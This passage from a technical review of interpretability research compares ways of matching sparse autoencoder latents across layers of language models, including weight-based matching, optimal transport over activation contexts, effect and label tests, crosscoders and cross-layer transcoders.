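for three dictionaries $P$: the stream before the layer ($R$), the MLP output ($M$) and the attention output ($A$). All directions have length 1, so each score is the cosine similarity with the nearest latent in that dictionary. The scores separate latents that the stream has carried over, latents that the layer has altered and latents that are new. A latent with no high score stays unexplained. The cut-off for a high score varies by layer.

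In the three-latent example, the recipe latent's nearest predecessor is still "web addresses", but the match is now recognizably poor, with a score of 0.10. If the MLP dictionary contains a direction with a similarity of 0.85 to the recipe latent, the latent counts as new. In the legal example, "contracts" and "court rulings" can both have "legal text" as their predecessor, so the split remains visible.

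The team chained these matches into what they call flow graphs. One starts from a particle-physics latent at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B and contains a residual-stream latent at every layer. From layer 7 to layer 25, 17 of the 19 labels mention particle physics. These labels probably repeat one concept or a few closely related ones, although their emphasis moves from measurements to gauge bosons and the Standard Model. The chain is less convincing in the early layers, where Neuronpedia's label for the layer-0 latent is about neglect or care in families.

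The links also vary in strength. At layer 7, the nearest latent in the earlier stream is about dark matter and scores 0.30, while an MLP latent for datasets and classification scores 0.82. At layer 17, the scores are 0.48 for the earlier stream and 0.79 for the MLP. In one steering experiment, Laptev and colleagues cut chains wherever the earlier-stream score fell below 0.5. That rule would divide this chain into at least three pieces, two of them about particle physics.

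Another chain leads from a layer-12 latent for London back to latents about fashion. Earlier research found that strongly boosting the London latent made Gemma write about fashion shows and art exhibitions. Laptev and colleagues take this as a sign that the latent inherited some of the earlier latents' meaning. They may be right, but London and fashion are still different concepts, so grouping all the labels in a chain can merge distinct concepts as well as remove duplicates.

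### Testing the assigned origins

In their check against activations on 5,000 tokens, Laptev and colleagues sorted active latents into eight groups. Seven were for the different combinations of active predecessors, and the eighth, "From nowhere", was for latents with no active predecessors.

The similarity scores tended to differ between groups. For example, latents with only an active MLP predecessor differed in attention score from those with both active MLP and attention predecessors in every statistical test. The other two scores differed in 67 and 72 per cent of tests. The tests used a strict significance level of 0.001, but even a small difference can be statistically significant when each group contains many latents.

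In Gemma, "From nowhere" was the largest group. The team suggests that some of these latents fire sporadically and that others have the wrong match. A latent's group also varied from token to token, which suggests that one set of weights may indicate where a latent's direction comes from but can't determine its source on every token.

They then tested whether predecessors cause the later latents to fire. At layers 6, 12 and 18 they collected 13,106 active latents, subtracted a matched predecessor's contribution from the model's activations and checked whether the target latent stopped firing. Removing the nearest predecessor worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five nearest. In most cases, though, a target stopped firing only when they removed all its active predecessors. In many cases it was as likely to keep firing with no matched predecessor active as to stop.

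This is better evidence than similarity alone, but the test is fairly easy to pass for a latent carried over from the earlier stream. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, subtracting one removes most of what the other latent detects. The target latent would probably stop activating whether or not the two had the same meaning in other contexts.

Steering experiments give some further support. To suppress scientific topics in generated text, the team reduced latents from the flow graphs at several layers, which worked better than reducing only the ten latents they started with. In a smaller experiment on research methodology, the most effective layer was layer 5, which had none of the original latents. The graphs evidently included useful related directions, but a direction can influence a topic without duplicating the latent that led to it.

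The paper's appendix reports that attention predecessors were much more common in Llama Scope, which complicates the finding that few latents come from attention. Laptev and colleagues suspect that they hadn't trained their own attention dictionaries for Gemma well enough. The groups in Llama Scope were also more even in size and slightly harder to tell apart by their scores. Llama Scope's later layers showed the same rise in latents carried over from the earlier stream.

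### How the two methods differ

SAE Match works best if two dictionaries contain nearly the same latents, while Feature Flow requires only that a latent's source, if it has one, points in a similar direction. This difference matters most when latents don't correspond one to one across layers.

| Change between layers | SAE Match | Feature Flow, matching backward |
|---|---|---|
| One latent splits into two | Keeps one link and forces the other piece into a different pair | Can link both pieces to the old latent |
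| Two latents merge | Keeps one link and forces the other old latent into a different pair | Links the new latent to the nearer of the two |
| A latent disappears | Gives it an unrelated partner | May leave it with no successor |
| A latent appears | Gives it an unrelated partner | Gives it a low earlier-stream score |

Nearest-neighbour matching can also compare dictionaries of different widths, which a complete one-to-one assignment can't. Laptev and colleagues describe only one direct comparison of the two approaches in detail. They used matched latents from layer 14 to reconstruct activations at layer 15, and simple cosine matching explained more variance than any of the one-to-one assignments. The test covered a single pair of layers, and reconstruction doesn't establish that the matched latents have the same meaning.

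The choice of matching method matters less when two dictionaries contain similar latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of width 16,384 on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. With a cosine cut-off of 0.7, nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching found almost the same set of matched latents. Of the latents matched by either method, 97.8 per cent were matched by both.

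In the same experiment, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs on average, so about a quarter of comparisons failed even though the layer and the training data were identical. A latent with no match at the next layer may therefore be an accident of training. The problem could be worse in wide dictionaries, given the 30 per cent overlap that Paulo and Belrose found at width 131K. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that latents which rarely reappeared tended to respond to surface features such as word fragments. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9 per cent of the labels for these latents, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable latents. Early layers tend to contain more such latents, so random variation between training runs may partly explain SAE Match's poor results there.

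Both methods can also miss causal links between latents with different directions. Droste and colleagues lowered their cosine cut-off from 0.7 to 0.4 and still missed 62 per cent of strong cases in Pythia-160M and 19 per cent of those they checked in Gemma 3 4B. When they removed residual-stream latents in Pythia, the effect on MLP latents was strong in 92 per cent of 4,096 highly ranked pairs. A latent that Feature Flow classes as new may therefore depend heavily on older ones, and its new direction doesn't necessarily represent a new concept.

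Neither one-to-one chains nor backward nearest-neighbour trees give a count of concepts without a cut-off for rejecting weak matches. The 26 residual-stream dictionaries of width 16,384 for Gemma 2 2B contain 425,984 latents. If every latent after layer 0 has one link to the layer before, both methods always produce 16,384 groups, whatever the model represents. Each rejected link adds one group, so rejecting a tenth of the 409,600 links gives 57,344 groups and rejecting half gives 221,184.

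## Matching latents by activations, effects and labels

A more direct way to match latents is to run the model on some text, record where each latent fires and measure how well the records of two latents agree. This shows whether they respond to the same passages, which matching by weights can't do.

### Latents that fire together

Suppose a sample has twelve tokens and the first four are legal text. A "legal text" latent fires on exactly those four. The table compares this latent with three latents at the next layer. Every activation is either 0 or 1.

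| Latent at the next layer | Fires on tokens | Jaccard similarity | Correlation | Share of its firings that are on legal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of "legal text" | 1 to 4 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| "Court rulings" | 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 100% |
| "Capital letters" | 3 to 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 33% |

The "court rulings" latent fires only inside legal text, but its Jaccard similarity is no higher than that of the unrelated "capital letters" latent. Correlation distinguishes the two, but the value for "court rulings", 0.43, is far below the 0.95 that Balcells and colleagues required in GPT-2. Only the measure in the last column, which they call necessity, gives "court rulings" the maximum score.

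The narrow latent scores low because it is rare. If a child latent fires on a fraction $p_c$ of tokens, its parent fires on a fraction $p_p$, and the child never fires without the parent, then

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{p_c}{p_p}, \qquad \text{correlation} = \sqrt{\frac{p_c\,(1-p_p)}{p_p\,(1-p_c)}} .$$

The correlation formula treats activations as on or off. In Gemma 2 2B, the "downloading files" latent at layer 16 fires about a third as often as the similar latent at layer 20. Even if the layer 16 latent never fires without the layer 20 one, their Jaccard similarity can be at most 0.32 and their on-off correlation at most 0.57. A test designed to find near-copies would probably reject this pair, whatever the two latents have in common.

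Necessity has the opposite weakness, because a parent that fires on half of all tokens will cover about half the firings of any unrelated latent. Necessity is therefore meaningful only relative to the parent's overall firing rate. In the table, "legal text" fires on a third of the tokens, so chance alone would produce the 33 per cent for "capital letters".

None of these measures detects absorption, because a "short" latent never fires on the same token as the "starts with S" latent it has absorbed from.

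Long before sparse autoencoders were common, *Convergent Learning* (2015) matched units between two image-recognition networks by correlating their activations on 5,000 images. It compared one-to-one matching with matching that let several units share a best partner, which is also how SAE Match and Feature Flow differ.

### Moving one set of contexts onto another

Two latents can also respond to the same subject in different passages. A sample might contain one sentence about a contract that activates only the first latent and another that activates only the second. Token-by-token measures count that as disagreement. Cao and colleagues instead ask how close together the two latents' contexts are in the model's own activation space:

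1. For each latent, they take the tokens on which it fires most strongly, up to 500 of them, and weight each by its share of the total activation.
2. They represent every one of those tokens by the model's activation vector at the target latent's layer. A latent from another layer chooses its own tokens, but the vectors for those tokens come from the target layer.
3. They find the cheapest way to move one weighted set onto the other. Moving a weight costs the amount moved times the distance.

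The last step is called optimal transport. If $z_p$ and $z_q$ are the vectors for two tokens and $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved between them, the distance between latents $i$ and $j$ is

$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\,\lVert z_p - z_q \rVert ,$$

where the moves must use up all of latent $i$'s weights and add up to latent $j$'s.

For example, suppose the target latent has activations of 6 and 2 on two tokens, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The tokens' vectors are (0, 0) and (4, 0). A candidate latent from another layer fires equally on two different tokens, whose vectors at the target layer are (0, 3) and (4, 3). The optimal transport plan has three moves.

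| Move | Weight | Distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0, 3) | 0.50 | 3 | 1.50 |
| (0, 0) to (4, 3) | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| (4, 0) to (4, 3) | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **3.50** |

The two latents share no tokens, so their Jaccard similarity is 0, but their distance of 3.5 can still be compared with those of other candidates. For example, a candidate that fired equally on the target's two tokens would have a distance of 1.

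Doubling all of a latent's activations leaves its weights unchanged, so differences in scale between layers don't matter and thresholds don't need to be folded in. To save computation, Cao and colleagues first compare the average positions of the contexts, then solve the transport problem for only the 25 nearest candidates and take the closest as the match.

Sampling error provably can't change the match if the best candidate beats the second-best by more than twice the largest error. This guarantee fails when the top two candidates in the other dictionary are near-copies of each other, because both are almost equally close to the target. The method then returns one copy and leaves the other unmatched.

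### How much the contexts help

Cao and colleagues tested the method on 100 latents for each pair of layers. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to caption each latent from the text that activates it, then to rate the two captions in each match as similar, possibly similar or different. The table gives the percentage of matches rated similar. "Decoder cosine" is Feature Flow's nearest-neighbour rule. The version of SAE Match here uses only decoder vectors.

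| Layers matched | Optimal transport | Decoder cosine | SAE Match | Decoder cosine, chained | SAE Match, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 | | |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 | | |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
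| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |

The difference between the two models is probably due in large part to which activations the dictionaries were trained on. For Gemma, the team used Gemma Scope's MLP-output dictionaries, and for GPT-2 they trained their own on the residual stream. Directions tend to persist across layers in the residual stream, so comparing them works nearly as well as comparing the contexts in which latents activate. But the MLPs of two layers can both respond to legal text while adding quite different vectors, and comparing those vectors by cosine similarity would miss the duplication.

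The Gemma figures suggest that decoder cosine misses many repeated labels in MLP dictionaries, which make up about a third of Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. This experiment didn't include residual-stream dictionaries, so it doesn't overturn the earlier results on them.

The two-point lead over decoder cosine on adjacent GPT-2 layers is too small to mean much. The published margins of about two points cover only the variation between repeated runs of the judge. The choice of 100 latents adds about eight points of uncertainty to each figure, although using the same latents for every method makes the comparison somewhat more precise. When Cao and colleagues reran their method on the same targets, the GPT-2 score rose from 68.2 to 72.2, even though at least 86 per cent of the matches in each setting were unchanged. The 38-point lead on adjacent Gemma layers is much too large to be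 explained by these uncertainties.

Most of that lead comes from using contexts at all. A simpler variant, which compares only the average position of each latent's contexts, scored 55.2 on adjacent Gemma layers. It did better than the full method between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma (39.6) and between layers 0 and 11 of GPT-2 (19.6). Even with one context per latent, the method scored 37.6 on the adjacent Gemma layers, well ahead of decoder cosine. With 16 contexts it scored 61.0, and more contexts did not raise the score on those layers.

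Cao and colleagues also replaced the original latents with their matches and measured the model's prediction loss. On adjacent Gemma layers, the loss was 2.74784 with optimal transport, 2.74774 with decoder cosine, and 2.74804 with a third method, which picks the earlier latent with the greatest estimated influence on the target. The judge accepted only 27 per cent of the third method's matches, yet the loss was nearly the same, so this test can't confirm the judge's verdicts.

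The same distance can sort latents from many layers into groups. For each of 200 prompts, the team collected 50 latents that influenced the model's prediction and sorted them into five groups. A language model captioned half of each group, then tried to pick out the other half from a mixture with an equal number of latents from outside the group. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. In Gemma, the language model was right 60 per cent of the time with these groups and 52 per cent with groups based on decoder cosine. In GPT-2, the two methods tied at 69 per cent. The team chose the number of groups beforehand, so the procedure can't count concepts.

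### Removing one latent or the other

Two latents could respond to the same passages and still have different effects on the model. An effect test compares how the model's output changes when each latent is removed in turn. Laptev, Droste and their colleagues instead removed one latent to see how another's activation changed. Their experiments show whether the first latent contributes to the second's activation, but not whether the two affect the output in the same way.

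Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran an effect test on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision models that turn an image into a set of vectors, mostly one for each patch. In each of three settings, Li trained five dictionaries on the same layer from different random seeds. Li then sampled 128 latents from each and used their decoder directions to match them one-to-one with latents in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs. Let $\delta$ be the change in the model's output when the first latent's contribution is removed, and $\delta'$ the change when its match's contribution is removed. The error is

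$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match whose effect points the same way but is half as large has an error of exactly 0.25 and just passes.

Li counts a match as strong if the decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7 and the encoder directions do too.

| Setting | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Strong matches | Strong matches that fail |
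|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, width 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 208 (41%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11, width 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 281 (21%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, width 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 226 (11%) |

In these settings, every pair that passed was also a strong match. The two tests therefore disagree at this cut-off only when strong matches have different effects, which is true of between one in nine and two in five of them. Chance matches don't explain the passes, since none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents.

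A stricter rule, with cut-offs of 0.96 for decoder directions and 0.71 for encoder directions, predicted the outcome much better. Li fitted these cut-offs on a separate setting. The rule was wrong on 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs, mostly because it rejected pairs that passed. In every setting, fewer than 2 per cent of the pairs it accepted failed. Nearly identical directions were therefore good evidence of equal effects in these models, while a decoder cosine between 0.7 and 0.96 was much weaker evidence.

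Li also compares what two latents add at the layer itself, before later layers process it. The error there is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Whatever the value of $r$, this can't be lower than $1 - c^2\rho^2$. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, twice the allowed amount, even if the two latents always fire together. To pass, a pair needs $c\rho$ of at least 0.87.

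The formula also treats a fragment as a different latent from its parent, not a copy, however similar their labels are. Suppose a child has the same direction and strength as its parent but fires on only one of the parent's four tokens. Then $\rho$ is 0.5, and the error is 0.75 when the parent is the reference and 3 when the child is, so the pair fails whichever latent is the reference.

A cut-off on this layer error was wrong on only 23 to 34 pairs in each setting. It is also much faster than the full test. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the full test took an extra 1.08 seconds per pair, compared with 0.01 seconds for the layer error. Testing 16,384 pairs would therefore take nearly five hours with the full test and less than three minutes with the layer error. But on images that Li had not used before, one pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451. Its two latents added nearly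 the same vectors, and the later layers amplified the small difference between them.

Matching latents by decoder direction alone can produce false matches. Li copied each dictionary and shuffled the copy's encoder weights among its latents, so each copied latent kept its decoder direction but fired on different tokens. Each latent and its copy had a decoder cosine of 1, but none of the 640 pairs in each setting passed.

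A latent's partner can also be a poor match even when encoder and decoder weights both select it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this agreement only identifies the best available partner in a one-to-one assignment. If a latent has no counterpart, both sets of weights could select the same unrelated latent, with cosine similarities of 0.2 and 0.25.

Some pairs might fail because the second dictionary splits a latent into several. To check, Li replaced the single match with a sum of up to eight latents, and then with a weighted sum of the whole dictionary. The first method raised the number of passing pairs by at most five in any setting, and the second by between 41 and 62. Splitting therefore explains few of the failures, at least in these vision models.

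Nobody has yet run this test between layers of Gemma or Llama, and a true copy might fail it there. Removing a concept after layer 19 stops layer 20 from using it, but removing it after layer 20 does not, so the two outputs will differ by whatever layer 20 does with the concept. Passing the test between layers would be good evidence of duplication, but a failure would be harder to interpret.

### Comparing labels

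Comparing labels takes much less computation than comparing effects, because a search for duplicates needs only the published text. But Li's experiment shows that two latents can share a label even when they fail the effect test. Li named a latent after a category of object in annotated photographs if that category accounted for at least half of the latent's activation. More than nine in ten latents got no name, which left too few for a firm conclusion. Where both latents in a pair had names, the names agreed for all 201 pairs that passed the effect test and for 29 of the 30 that failed.

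Paulo and colleagues compared labels across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of width 16,384. They first paired the latents one-to-one by decoder direction. They then used a language model to turn each explanation into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and added up the products

$$\sum_i \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_{\pi(i)},$$

where $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the embedding for a latent at one layer and $\mathbf{v}_{\pi(i)}$ the embedding for its partner at the next. They left out pairs in which either latent lacked an explanation. Labels overlapped more between neighbouring residual-stream dictionaries than between neighbouring MLP dictionaries. The team concluded that someone with limited computing power should train wider dictionaries on every few layers of the residual stream, or use MLP outputs if variety matters most.

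The MLP result may partly reflect poor matches, because Paulo and colleagues paired MLP latents by direction. In Cao and colleagues' test on the smaller Gemma model, matching by direction found a similar MLP latent at the next layer only about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for matching by contexts. MLP labels could therefore repeat more often than Paulo and colleagues' comparison suggests.

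Paulo and colleagues also wanted to use the comparison to check their labels, since very different explanations for "the same" latent at two layers would suggest that the labelling was unreliable. But a low overlap score is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the labels are unreliable, that the match is wrong or that the concept has changed.

### One label for two latents, and two for one

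A vague label can make different latents look like duplicates. Paulo and colleagues give an example from layer 0 of Gemma 2 9B, where the explainer described a latent as responding to proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, a description that would fit thousands of latents. Given this label, a scorer model had an accuracy of 0.68 in identifying passages on which the latent fired and 0.56 in identifying the exact words, where chance is 0.5. They also cite work showing that many explanations can't distinguish a latent from very similar ones.

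The opposite error is to give different labels to latents that fire on the same thing. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) found two Gemma Scope latents at different layers of Gemma 2 2B that both fire on the token "Advertisement". One had the label "the word Advertisement" and the other "advertisement markers". A search for identical labels would miss this match, even though a reader would notice it.

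Boggust and colleagues labelled the same GPT-2 latents five times each, using a different random sample of activating passages each time. The wording was identical 12.2 per cent of the time with Neuronpedia's older default method, and never with a version of Paulo and colleagues' method, which writes longer labels. If true copies behaved like one latent labelled twice, a search for identical wording would find about one in eight of them with the first method and none with the second.

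Comparing embeddings would match labels that differ only in wording, but sometimes two labels for one latent differ in meaning. Paulo and colleagues used an explainer model to label a latent at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B twice. One label, based on the passages on which the latent fired most strongly, described food, often leftovers. The other, based on a random selection of passages on which it fired, described words near prepositions and articles. The food label scored 0.89 on both accuracy tests, while the other scored 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than chance, so a filter on label scores would have removed it.

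It would have missed another case, a layer-8 latent that fires on "buffer", "buffet", "Buffy" and similar words. The label generated from the strongest passages was about buffers as barriers or protection, while the label from random passages also mentioned "buff" and "Buffy". The narrower label still scored 0.80 and 0.74, but matching by that label would pair this latent with one for physical barriers.

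Boggust and colleagues propose replacing free text with a small formal language that has separate patterns for an exact string, the forms of a word and a category of words. Both advertisement latents then got the same description, and repeated labelling of GPT-2 latents gave identical results 33.6 per cent of the time. The descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary ones. More uniform labels reveal more real duplicates, but they risk creating false ones because shorter descriptions can be too broad. For example, one latent that fires on the names of famous musicians got the category "musician", which would also cover the word "guitarist".

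### Label errors in the matching scores

These errors also affect the evidence for the matching methods, because most studies score matches with a language model that reads labels. Balagansky and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare Neuronpedia's labels, while Cao and colleagues had their judge compare captions that it had written itself. If a fraction $q$ of matches are correct, and the judge accepts correct matches at a rate $s$ and wrong ones at a rate $f$, then the published score is

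$$qs + (1-q)f .$$

If $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$, the optimal-transport score of 58.6 per cent for adjacent Gemma layers would mean that 71 per cent of those matches were correct, and the cosine score of 20.4 per cent would mean that 21 per cent were correct.

However, $f$ may not be the same for both methods. Optimal transport matches latents by comparing the text on which they fire most strongly, and the judge's captions come from the same kind of text. Its wrong matches are therefore likely to share a topic, and the judge may accept more of them than of decoder cosine's. If $f$ were 0.3 for optimal transport, only 57 per cent of its matches would be correct, and its lead over decoder cosine would fall from 51 points to 37.

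In one experiment, Cao and colleagues avoided labels by using latents whose behaviour they could plot exactly. They gave Gemma 2 2B all 100 single-digit sums, such as "5+3=", and recorded which MLP latents at layer 19 fired on the equals sign. This gave each latent a ten-by-ten grid of activations, in which a latent for "the first number is 5" would fill one row.

A latent for "the second number is 5" would fill one column and share a single square with that row, so the two latents' Jaccard similarity would be only 1/19, or about 0.05. A language model might still label both "addition problems" and accept them as a match, because a typical label wouldn't capture such a fine distinction.

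The team kept latents that fired on 5 to 50 of the sums and used each method to find each latent's closest match in that set. Ten volunteers reviewed the matches for 100 target latents without knowing which method had produced each match. They marked every match that had the same meaning as the target and picked the best one, but could skip a target if nothing fitted. They rated the matches from optimal transport substantially higher than those from the other methods.

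This is better evidence than the caption scores that comparing latents by context can reveal similarities not visible in their directions. But all the latents came from one dictionary and one narrow task, so the result doesn't show how well the method finds copies across layers. Most concepts also have no equivalent of the ten-by-ten grid, so researchers have to rely on labels to check their matches.

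## Training one dictionary across several layers or widths

Researchers can avoid much of the matching problem by training a dictionary that gives a repeated concept one latent. Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAE does this for concepts that keep the same direction from layer to layer. Other designs allow the direction to change, and Matryoshka SAEs apply a similar idea across widths.

### Crosscoders

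Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, train one dictionary on the activation vectors $\mathbf{x}_\ell$ of several layers at once:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}_\ell + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_\ell = W^\ell_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}^\ell_{\text{dec}} .$$

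Each crosscoder latent has one activation per token but a separate decoder vector for each layer. In the earlier two-layer example, the legal-text vector was (0, 5) after layer 5 and (3, 4) after layer 6. One latent with an activation of 5 can produce both vectors, and three latents replace the five in the separate dictionaries.

| Latent | Decoder vector, layer 5 | Decoder vector, layer 6 | Lengths |
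|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, 1 |
| Legal text | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1, 1 |
| End of a list | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | 0, 1 |

The lengths (norms) of the decoder vectors show where in the model each concept is present. The list latent has a length of 0 at layer 5, so it contributes nothing there.

If $\mathbf{d}_i^\ell$ is latent $i$'s decoder vector at layer $\ell$, training minimises

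$$\sum_\ell \lVert \mathbf{x}_\ell - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^\ell \rVert .$$

The legal-text latent has a penalty of 5 × (1 + 1) = 10, in units of $\lambda$. Two separate latents, each with an activation of 5, would have the same total penalty. Sharing one latent therefore does not reduce the penalty here, but it frees a dictionary entry for another concept.

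Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder trained on all layers of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had substantially lower loss, which they took as evidence of significant redundancy between layers. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

Those two results allow a rough estimate of the redundancy. For the same training length, a crosscoder takes 18 times as much computation per latent as the separate dictionaries. If it reaches the same loss with only twice the computation, it must have about a ninth as many latents. But the team optimised training length as well as width, so the true ratio could be quite different, and the two sets of latents may not cover the same concepts even at equal loss.

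In a random sample of 50 crosscoder latents, most had decoder vectors that were longest at one layer and shorter before and after it, though many latents still had fairly long vectors at most or all layers. The vectors' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially, even between layers where the vectors were long. A dictionary that requires one fixed direction would split up some of these latents.

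Crosscoders instead require a latent's relative strength at each layer to be the same on every token. In the earlier example, where a latent fires at layers 3 and 4 on one token and at layers 9 and 10 on another, a crosscoder would need two latents to represent the concept accurately. A multi-layer SAE needs only one, provided the direction stays the same.

Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder to reconstruct both the residual stream before an MLP and the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. The two decoder directions of a shared latent were only weakly similar on average. MLPs therefore seem to pass on many concepts in a new direction, which may help explain why cosine similarity performed so badly on Gemma Scope's MLP dictionaries.

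### Cross-layer transcoders

Duplicate latents also complicate circuit diagrams, which show how latents influence one another and the model's output. Suppose two concepts are present at five consecutive layers, and the model combines them into a third concept that is present at the last three. An ideal crosscoder needs three latents for this, while separate dictionaries need 13, and their diagram also needs arrows from each latent to its copy at the next layer.

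Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a related design, the cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $\mathbf{a}^{k}$ contains the activations of the latents that read layer $k$, the prediction for layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{k} .$$

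If the MLPs at seven layers all strengthen the same concept, a cross-layer transcoder can account for all seven contributions with one early latent. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with latents at layer 1. In example diagrams for a capital-city analogy, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

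Shorter paths are easier to read but can hide steps the model takes. In the separate transcoders, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The cross-layer diagram didn't show this. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed latents, the effects predicted by their replacement model matched the real ones fairly well one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew substantially over further layers.

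The sparsity penalty can encourage a cross-layer transcoder to skip intermediate steps. Suppose "Copenhagen" leads the model to "Denmark", which then leads it to "Danish". If this always happens, a single Copenhagen latent can supply the later outputs for all three concepts, and the other two latents don't need to fire. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of rewriting in a toy model whose true circuit is known, and gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. A low latent count in a cross-layer transcoder could therefore mean that it has removed duplicates or left out intermediate concepts.

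### Sharing among similar layers

Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, train one ordinary SAE for each group of similar layers. They cluster the layers by the angular distance between their residual-stream vectors, averaged over 10 million tokens. They choose the smallest number of groups for which the largest distance within a group averages less than 0.2. On their scale, 0.5 means perpendicular, so 0.2 is an angle of 36 degrees, or a cosine similarity of 0.81.

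The first 15 layers of Pythia-1B were divided into six groups of two to four layers each, and the final layer needed its own dictionary. A concept present at all 15 layers could therefore have six latents instead of 15. Across the three Pythia models, grouping reduced computation by 42 to 54 per cent and increased the unexplained variance by about 1.5 percentage points, while label quality hardly changed.

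Reconstruction worsened faster beyond a distance of about 0.2, and a single dictionary for all the layers did worst. Lindsey and colleagues found no such turning point when they varied how many neighbouring layers each crosscoder latent covered. If rotation is the main obstacle, that would explain the difference, since a crosscoder, unlike a Group-SAE, can give a latent a new direction at each layer.

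RouteSAE also uses one shared dictionary, but adds a router, a small network that chooses one layer for each token. The dictionary encodes and reconstructs only that layer's vector. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained it on the middle half of the layers in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With 64 active latents, RouteSAE had 22.5 per cent more latents that were interpretable than a baseline SAE, and their average interpretability score was 22.3 per cent higher.

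A larger number of interpretable latents doesn't show that there are fewer duplicates. Shi and colleagues counted latents that exceeded a fixed activation threshold in at least four contexts, without checking whether any two represented the same concept. Choosing layers at random sometimes produced even more interpretable latents. The router also discards the vectors from the layers it doesn't choose, so it can't show whether a concept persists in them. The team acknowledges that RouteSAE isn't yet optimised for finding concepts that span layers.

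A method from November 2026 keeps a separate dictionary for each layer but trains the latents to predict those at the next. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, call it Sparse-to-Sparse learning, or S2S. After initial training, they work backwards from the last layer:

1. They encode one layer's vector, keeping 32 active latents.
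2. They decode those latents into a prediction of the next layer's vector.
3. They encode this prediction with the next layer's dictionary, which they have already trained and frozen.
4. They adjust the earlier dictionary so that the predicted latents match those that fire on the real vector.

The paper tests how clearly latents correspond by calculating how strongly each latent's decoder direction aligns with every encoder direction at the next layer. With S2S, the five strongest links in GPT-2 Large accounted for 54.5 per cent of the total alignment, compared with 23.1 per cent for ordinary SAEs and 37.4 per cent for crosscoders. S2S training optimises something close to this measure, which partly explains the high score.

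Labels provide a more independent check. In a preliminary test on latents from one layer of GPT-2 Large, a language model judged that 72 per cent of 50 linked pairs from S2S represented the same concept. The figure was 48 per cent for 50 pairs from SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, and 2 per cent for random S2S pairs.

S2S doesn't reduce the number of latents, but it could make their repetition easier to trace. Some chains also split, as when a latent for speech led to one for what someone said and another for who said it. Kaneko and colleagues also tried forcing all layers to use the same encoder, but this gave weaker correspondence than ordinary SAEs, so sharing an index is evidently not enough to make latents at different layers represent the same concept.

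### Nested widths

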